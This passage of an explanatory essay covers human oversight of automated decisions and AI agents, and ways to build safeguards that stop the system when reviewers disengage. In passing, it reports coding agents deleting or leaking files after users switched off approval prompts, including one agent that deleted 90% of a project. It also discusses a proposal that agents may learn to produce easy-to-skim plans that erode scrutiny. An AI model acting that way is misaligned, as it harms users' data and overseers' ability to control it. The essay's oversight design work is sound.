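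The courts have not yet decided whether the reviews were lawful. At the end of March 2025, a federal judge let at least some of the plaintiffs pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. He drew on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025)). He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025)). By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and both sides had agreed to coordinate witness questioning with a second class action in Connecticut (*Joint Stipulation* (2026)).

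According to the investigation, adding a doctor's signature to Michigan's process would have achieved little. The doctors were there and had authority, but the work was organised so that using that authority would slow them down.

### When users switch off the brakes on AI agents

The person who removes a coding agent's safety brake is often the person it protects. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged or leaked files or were vulnerable to doing so. Automatic approval was one of the causes in 80 reports. Some of these users had switched on "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"), which lets the agent act without asking. In 31 reports, the request for approval didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports had both problems, so 105 had at least one.

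Zhong and colleagues blame the design of the prompts as much as the users, who might otherwise face hundreds of them in a session. Restrictions that block legitimate work also lead users to turn off safeguards. One user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The 80 reports don't show how much automatic approval raises the risk, because nobody knows how many people use it without trouble. People also tend to report disasters more than near misses, and 83 of the 290 reports describe weaknesses that had not yet led to demonstrated harm. Still, the reports show that a brake may not last if it interrupts people too often.

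Time pressure appears more directly in interviews. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. One interviewee, describing a three-hour deadline, said "I'm not going to read anything" and would let the agent generate the code, test it and ship it. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish.

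Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 21% approved requests by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. About 42% sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because they were short of time, tired or had too much information. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 70% supervised important or risky work more closely.

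This is roughly what the trade-off predicts, since people save effort where they think it matters least. But the answers are self-reported, and the volunteers may have had stronger views on permissions than most people. Familiarity also made people less careful even when they had no deadline, as it did with train drivers and the testers of Claude Code, so relieving time pressure would solve only part of the problem.

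Companies often strengthen their brakes after a failure, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion and Amazon did after its website incidents in March 2026. Amazon's extra reviews by senior engineers may have been sensible even if Eric Brandwine of Amazon is right about routine approval. The law of stretched systems predicts that each reviewer will gradually get more changes to check as memories of the incidents fade. Amazon could test this by measuring how long reviewers spend on each change now and repeating the measurement in a year.

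A brake that takes less of people's time is more likely to last. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and interrupts the work only to ask about sensitive access. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage, and the system held the other changes for the user to review. However, that final review could become a habit, and a user who has three hours left may accept a long list of changes as quickly as a single command.

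### When the delay is the injury

Some of the pressure for speed comes from people waiting for a decision. When the US Social Security Administration denies people disability benefits, they can ask a judge to hear their case. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that about 110,000 people who appealed between 2008 and 2019 died before getting a final decision, and that about 48,000 went bankrupt between 2014 and 2019 while waiting for one.

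These figures don't show that waiting killed or bankrupted the applicants. Many were seriously ill, and some would have lost their appeals. But those entitled to the money went without it for months or years when they could not work, and a carefully reasoned decision did not help those who had died before it was made. A reformer who only adds review steps to such a system will hurt people by making them wait longer.

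The agency set the judges a goal of 500 to 700 decisions a year. Their union sued in 2013, arguing that the goal pushed judges towards awarding benefits, because an award takes less time to write than a refusal. The courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the union was right about the effect. If it was, time pressure moved the judges in the opposite direction from Cigna's doctors. A hurried reviewer is likely to favour whichever answer takes the least work, so an organisation should find out which answer that is before it sets a pace.

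It can also speed up only the decisions that do little harm if they are wrong. The Social Security Administration has fast tracks for applicants whose illness clearly qualifies them or whose claims are very likely to succeed, and they don't speed up refusals. If PxDx only approved correctly coded claims at once, as Cigna says it does, few patients would want it slowed down.

The lender could let its software issue approvals and send every refusal to a person. With 900 approvals and 300 refusals a day, reviewing the refusals at three minutes each would take 15 hours, the work of almost two reviewers instead of seven and a half. Most applicants would get their answer immediately. But a wrong approval can also be ruinous, so the lender would still need a hard limit on the size of the loans the software may approve.

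Rushing a refusal may not save time overall. One patient in ProPublica's investigation, himself a doctor, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an independent reviewer reversed it seven months after the test. The quick first decision left the work of reviewing the case to the patient, later reviewers and an outside company.

### Who should control the brake

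The most direct organisational remedy is to give the brake to someone who isn't responsible for output. At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's head of operations for self-driving cars was also its safety manager, so the same person had to keep the cars running and decide when to stop them. That person had no background in safety management. Uber later created a separate safety department under people with more than 20 years' experience in the field. The NTSB recommended that Uber complete a safety management system with written policies, methods for assessing risks, continual checks that the protections work, and training.

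At the lender, this would mean the manager with the target of 1,200 decisions could ask for a higher pace limit but not set one. A risk officer would decide, but only after seeing evidence that reviewers can judge files at the new pace.

The owner of a brake needs independence from production, a duty to the people the decisions affect, and a way to report to someone outside the line of command, such as the board or a regulator. Cigna's lawyers did not process claims, yet by the former executive's account they cleared the system. They worked for the same company, and they were asked whether the process was legal. Michigan's managers changed course under pressure from outside the agency.

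Records make it harder to loosen a brake quietly. Each time a reviewer overrules the machine, or anyone changes, bypasses or switches off a brake, the organisation should record the person's name and reason. There is some demand for such records, since 58% of the users Salerno and colleagues surveyed wanted lasting logs of what their agents had done.

Uber's record-keeping is an example of what to avoid. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, but it kept records only of the checks that found a violation. Without the total number of checks, nobody could tell how common phone use was. The rate would be 1% if Uber made 1,800 checks, but 50%, and an urgent problem, if it made only 36. Someone also has to review the records. Uber's cameras filmed the driver in Tempe looking away from the road for up to 26.5 seconds at a time, but investigators found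 no evidence that anyone had watched earlier recordings of her.

Reviewers should have no output targets. A count of completed cases, like Cigna's scorecards or the targets under Robodebt, rewards reviewers for closing cases without opening the file. Managers still need to know how long applicants wait, and removing every measure of output could let backlogs grow like those for disability hearings. Waiting time should be the manager's target, because a manager can shorten it by hiring reviewers, simplifying the form or letting the software approve more of the safe cases, while a reviewer alone can only spend less time on each case.

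## How to build a brake that trips when the operator is bypassed

A manager who stops counting completed files still needs to know whether reviewers are judging the files they complete. A brake could check for signs that a person took part in each decision, and slow or stop the machine when those signs disappear. No one appears to have tested a complete brake of this kind. Airports have long used planted errors, and trading firms and carmakers already work under some of the stopping rules, but other parts are only proposals.

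### The safe state

Designers choose the safe state first because the disruption a stop causes determines how readily the brake should trip. The lender's safe state is a queue, in which the software keeps collecting income records but issues no decisions. Since applicants have to wait, the lender also needs a plan for a long stop. ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's guidance on auditing AI, suggests a fallback option, an agreed period for using it while developers fix the fault, and the possibility of switching to partly or fully manual work. The lender might have staff start processing the most urgent files by hand after one day.

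For benefit payments, the brake should freeze changes instead of payments, because using a queue as the safe state would leave people without money they depend on. Existing claimants would keep receiving their last amount, and the software could not cut benefits or issue fraud accusations. New claimants would need a provisional payment or a quick decision by staff. The agency would overpay some people, and it should decide beforehand how much of that to write off. Automatically reclaiming all of it could repeat Robodebt on a smaller scale.

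### The hold points

The next step is to list the actions that must wait for a person's approval, based on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. At the lender, these are refusals and any change to the scoring rules, the pace limit or the brake. Such changes are rare, so people are less likely to approve them out of habit.

EU trading firms already have such a hold point. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a person designated by senior management to authorise every new or substantially updated trading algorithm. The firm must also record who made and who approved each material change. For decisions that seriously affect a person, such as withdrawing funds, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that more than one person check independently, with a documented way to settle disagreements.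 Double review of every refusal would double the lender's staffing for refusals, so the lender might reserve double review for changes to the brake.

The hold point should be at the last step that every decision must pass, which for the lender is the program that sends the letters. A check inside the review screen would miss decisions that reached applicants by another route, as happened at Railway. The letter program would send a refusal only if a named reviewer had opened the application and the income records and then entered a decision. This is the simplest test of whether anyone has bypassed the operator, and it needs no statistics.

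### Review time and the pace limit

The lender has assumed that a proper review takes three minutes. It could test this by giving rested, experienced reviewers old files with known errors and varying the time allowed. Suppose they catch 35% of the errors with one minute per file, 60% with two, 80% with three and 82% with five. Three minutes is then a reasonable choice. Timing reviewers at their present pace would only confirm the 24 seconds they get now.

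At three minutes each, 160 files fill an eight-hour day. If the lender plans for 80% of that, the limit is 128 files, which take 384 minutes and leave 96 spare. If the reviewer disagrees with the software on five files a day and spends ten minutes rechecking each, that uses 50 of the spare minutes and leaves 46 for breaks, questions and interruptions. So 80% leaves little slack, and no experiment has established it as the right figure. EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift and ICO recommends a manageable caseload, but neither gives a number.

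The limit should be set in minutes instead of files. If applications from self-employed people take ten minutes each, 40 of them would take 400 minutes, which is more than the 384 one reviewer has.

The lender now has three honest options. The table assumes, as before, that 300 of the 1,200 daily decisions are refusals.

| Option | Reviewers | Files a person reviews each day | What happens to the rest |
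|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10 | 1,200 | Nothing is left over |
| Slow the system | 1 | 128 | 1,072 applicants a day wait or go elsewhere |
| Review all refusals and a sample of approvals | 3 | 376 | The software approves 824 alone |

Reviewing all 1,200 files a day at 128 per reviewer takes 1,200 ÷ 128 = 9.4 reviewers, so the lender needs ten. Ten can handle 1,280 files a day. If one is ill, the team can handle only 1,152, and the pace limit has to fall too.

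In the third option, three reviewers can handle 384 files. That covers the 300 refusals, about eight test files and 76 of the 900 approvals (8%), chosen at random. EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for auditing decision logs.

The third option is acceptable only if the lender admits that nobody reviews the other 824. The ICO accepts that one process can give some people meaningful human involvement and others none, but the decisions without it need the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK's data protection law. The lender must tell those applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene.

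For small loans, this is probably the best of the three. Every applicant the software would refuse gets a proper review, with less than a third of the staff needed to review every application. It still needs the hard limit on loan size, and applications above that limit add to the reviewers' work. To promise every applicant a human decision, the lender has to pay for ten reviewers or take far fewer applications.

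### Planting errors among real cases

Three minutes per file gives reviewers time to judge, and planted errors can show whether they do. Airports use this method in threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If so, the screener checks the bag again without the planted image.

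Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. The system had put them into 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

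However, the scores on planted images overstated screeners' performance on real items, of which they found 79%. In earlier research, screeners considered about a third of such images unrealistic, so some may be easy to spot as fakes.

The lender could plant errors in copies of closed files, so that no live applicant is affected. It might count an income twice or attach someone else's payslip, then add a wrong recommendation from the software. It should also remove a document from some files. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and the seven errors that none of them caught were all deletions. People may miss different kinds of errors, but a test that contains only false statements would not show whether they overlook missing documents.

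Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly

60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 46% to 74%

A catch rate of 60% is below the 80% that rested reviewers achieved, so the reviewer has probably become less careful, or the planted errors are harder than those in the first test. If 2% of real files are wrong, twice the rate assumed so far, the reviewer's 128 daily files contain about 2.6 errors, and about one gets through each day. Ten such reviewers would let through about ten of the lender's 24 daily errors.

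With five planted files every two days, this reviewer would see errors about twice as often as before. People tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, so the planted errors may also make reviewers more alert. This is one reason airports use them, but it means the result doesn't show how the same people would do without the test.

Fifty files are too few for comparing individual reviewers. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. It grows with the length of the test:

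*r*(*k*) = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of the original test and *r*(*k*) that of a test *k* times as long. A reliability of 0.7, enough for rough comparisons, took 93 to 189 images per screener, depending on the half-year. Reaching 0.9, which is preferable when a score has consequences for someone's job, would have taken 357 to 728. By the same formula, 50 images would give only about 0.4 to 0.55. At the lender's planting rate, even 357 images would take about seven months. The number of images needed rose over the four years because most screeners' scores became too high to distinguish between them. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images as the average approaches 90%.

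Similar tests could check the people who oversee AI agents at AI companies. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that US clinical laboratories must also process samples without being told the known results. AI companies have let outsiders plant failures to test their automatic monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who handle what those monitors flag. They expect any such test to overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

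### Other signs that a reviewer has stopped judging

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on Bainbridge's point about lost skill and on the habit of approving routine requests. They add that if developers treat those approvals as evidence of good work and train on them, the agent may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, which makes scrutiny even less likely. This effect of training is plausible, but the paper describes how it could happen without measuring whether it does.

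The paper collects possible remedies from earlier research and adds a few new ones. It tests none of them, and the evidence behind them varies.

| Measure | What it would mean for the lender | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Look for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant | Experiments on time pressure and overreliance; its use as an alarm is a proposal |
| Override rate | Look for reviewers who disagree with the software less and less | A study of alert fatigue in clinics; its use with AI agents is a proposal |
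| Evidence-seeking | Check whether reviewers open more records when a case is serious | New proposal |
| Planted errors | Count how many each reviewer catches | Field data from airports |
| Breaks | End long sessions before attention fades | Laboratory research on vigilance |
| Rotation | Move reviewers between tasks, with and without AI | Research on boredom in people supervising several drones; its use with AI agents is a proposal |
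| Role separation | Keep people who gain from an approval out of the review | A reasoned proposal, with no test cited |

Evidence-seeking is at least easy to count. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs, some with a planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and the server counted its look-ups. Nine look-ups were enough to check everything. The lender could count the records its reviewers open in the same way, but the experiment tested an AI model, so it can't show whether such counts reveal a tired person.

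Mitchell and colleagues also consider three objections. One is that the effects on people's thinking are modest and will fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions as it works. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The two tasks do differ, but the evidence for lasting harm is weaker. They rely on self-reports and a brain-activity study of people writing essays, and the two colonoscopy studies have conflicting results.

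Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that users rarely study explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can mislead them. A better screen also can't make up for a session that is too long.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI is well aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people want. One reply is that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that training on human ratings won't help if the raters have stopped paying attention. These are good reasons to have some oversight, but they don't establish that people should do all of it. Anthropic's test of Claude Code suggests that the best response to a failing human check on routine commands may be to replace it.

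### Surveillance and gaming

This monitoring is also surveillance of employees, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that managers could use the data for performance reviews. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. A reviewer could leave each file open for three minutes while reading the news, or open the income records without looking at them. If the lender tracked overrides, the reviewer could reject a few files at random.

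A test with planted errors is harder to fake, but a reviewer who flags every file will catch all 50. The lender should also plant sound files and count how many the reviewer wrongly flags. The airport's system didn't record false alarms in a usable form, so Buser and colleagues could measure only how often screeners caught threats.

The lender could reduce both problems by showing reviewers their own results first, giving managers only the team's figures, and keeping the data out of decisions about pay. Managers would then find it harder to deal with one persistently careless reviewer. For such cases they could use a longer test, under rules agreed with staff beforehand.

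### Routing review by the operator's load

A fixed limit of 128 files doesn't account for days when the reviewer can handle less. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose adjusting the flow of cases to the operator's current workload. Their example is a submarine technician who helps run the combat systems and would also watch for cyberattacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices. Wearable sensors would be impractical there, so the system would estimate workload from data the submarine already records. Being at periscope depth, tracking more than 15 nearby vessels, or making three manoeuvres in an hour would each count as high load.

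The system would separately estimate how exposed the network is to attack. During torpedo evasion with no outside connection, load is high and exposure low, so it would hold back minor alerts. During a routine radio session, exposure is high and load low, so it would show the technician more. For each alert, it would choose one of four actions:

- handle the alert automatically and log it
- ask the technician to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning
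- ask for a full check
- pass it to experts on shore, if the submarine can communicate

Conklin and colleagues' central hypothesis is that such data can predict when people will review badly, and their thresholds still need calibration. They recognise that automating more when the technician is busy could teach the technician to approve whatever remains, so they would keep every automatically handled case for audit and regularly send the technician some cases regardless of load.

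The proposal makes sense for attacks that need an immediate response, but it gives the machine more to decide when the operator is least able to supervise it. But loan applications can wait, so when the lender's reviewers are ill or have many difficult files, its software should release fewer files and let the queue grow instead of approving more by itself.

### When to trip

A missing review record should stop the decision at once, because one case is enough to show that something has gone wrong. Rules based on catch rates need more evidence. Suppose the lender stops sending files to any reviewer who catches fewer than 60% of recent planted errors, and that a good reviewer catches 80% on average and a disengaged one 40%. The table assumes ten reviewers, 240 working days a year and a fresh set of planted errors for each test.

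| Planted errors per test | Working days needed | Chance of stopping a good reviewer | False stops a year if all ten are good | Chance of stopping a disengaged reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5.8% | 70 | 68% |
| 10 | 4 | 3.3% | 20 | 83% |
| 20 | 8 | 1.0% | 3 | 94% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.03% | Fewer than 1 | 99.7% |

With five errors per test, the lender would wrongly stop a good reviewer more than once a week. Twenty is a reasonable compromise, though a disengaged reviewer could work for eight days before failing the test, handling about 1,000 files with 20 errors in them. They would miss about 12 of those errors, about eight more than a good reviewer would. A reviewer whose true catch rate is exactly 60% would fail the 20-error test about 40% of the time, so the threshold should be well below the rate the lender expects.

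The lender can check the whole team much faster, because ten reviewers see 50 planted errors in two days. If they catch fewer than 30 between them, the cause is probably something they share, such as a confusing new screen or pressure from a manager. The software should then stop issuing decisions altogether.

Cars already link a check on driver engagement to a brake. UN rules on driver assistance (published on EUR-Lex) forbid the system from starting a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, if it detects that the driver is disengaged. If the driver still doesn't respond after escalating warnings, the system must bring the car to a safe stop.

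### How to restart

The test for restarting should be stricter than the one for stopping, as with the controllers in Simplex. The EUR-Lex text similarly requires manufacturers to prevent driver assistance from switching rapidly on and off. After a stop, the lender's reviewer could take a break, go through the missed errors with a colleague, and resume at 64 files a day. The colleague would also recheck any of the reviewer's recent decisions that the lender could still change. To return to 128 files a day, the reviewer would have to catch at least 14 of 20 new planted errors, which would take four days at five planted errors a day. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors on average would pass this test 91% of the time, while one who catches 40% would pass less than 1% of the time.

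If the whole system has stopped, someone without an output target, such as the lender's risk officer, should find the cause before restarting it. EU trading rules similarly require a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

Restarting can bypass the reviewers if the lender releases the whole backlog at once. A one-day stop leaves 1,200 files waiting. Ten reviewers can handle only 80 files a day beyond the normal 1,200, and about 25 of those 80 are planted files. At the remaining 55 a day, clearing the backlog would take about 22 working days. The lender therefore needs temporary reviewers or paid overtime to clear such backlogs, and a good reason before it stops the whole system.

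If the brake keeps tripping for good reasons, the system itself is faulty. The EDPS advises that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be used until its owner has fixed it.

### Rehearsing the stop

An untested brake may fail when people need it, as the override did for the Ethiopian crew. EU trading firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. The European Commission also requires them to test their systems every year at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. For the lender, this would mean sending at least 2,400 test applications through a copy of the system in a day and checking that the pace limit holds.

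The rehearsal should also measure how quickly people respond. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring three delays: from the agent's action to the alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to the remedy. In their example of a surge that overwhelms reviewers, an incident produces 5,000 alerts and staff can review 50 a week, so clearing them would take almost two years. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, and a rehearsal could measure how much faster.

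EDPS wants operators to have the authority to halt the entire system without reprisal. The lender can test this by having an ordinary reviewer order a stop on a busy morning and seeing how the manager, who hasn't been warned, reacts. It could then leave the scores off until noon, so that reviewers decide from the income records alone. This tests the fallback and gives reviewers the regular manual practice that Bainbridge recommended.

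An organisation can complete a checklist without doing any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and tests with real people, which take far more resources. The lender could limit the resources needed by testing the full stop once a year and repeating the planted-error tests throughout the year.
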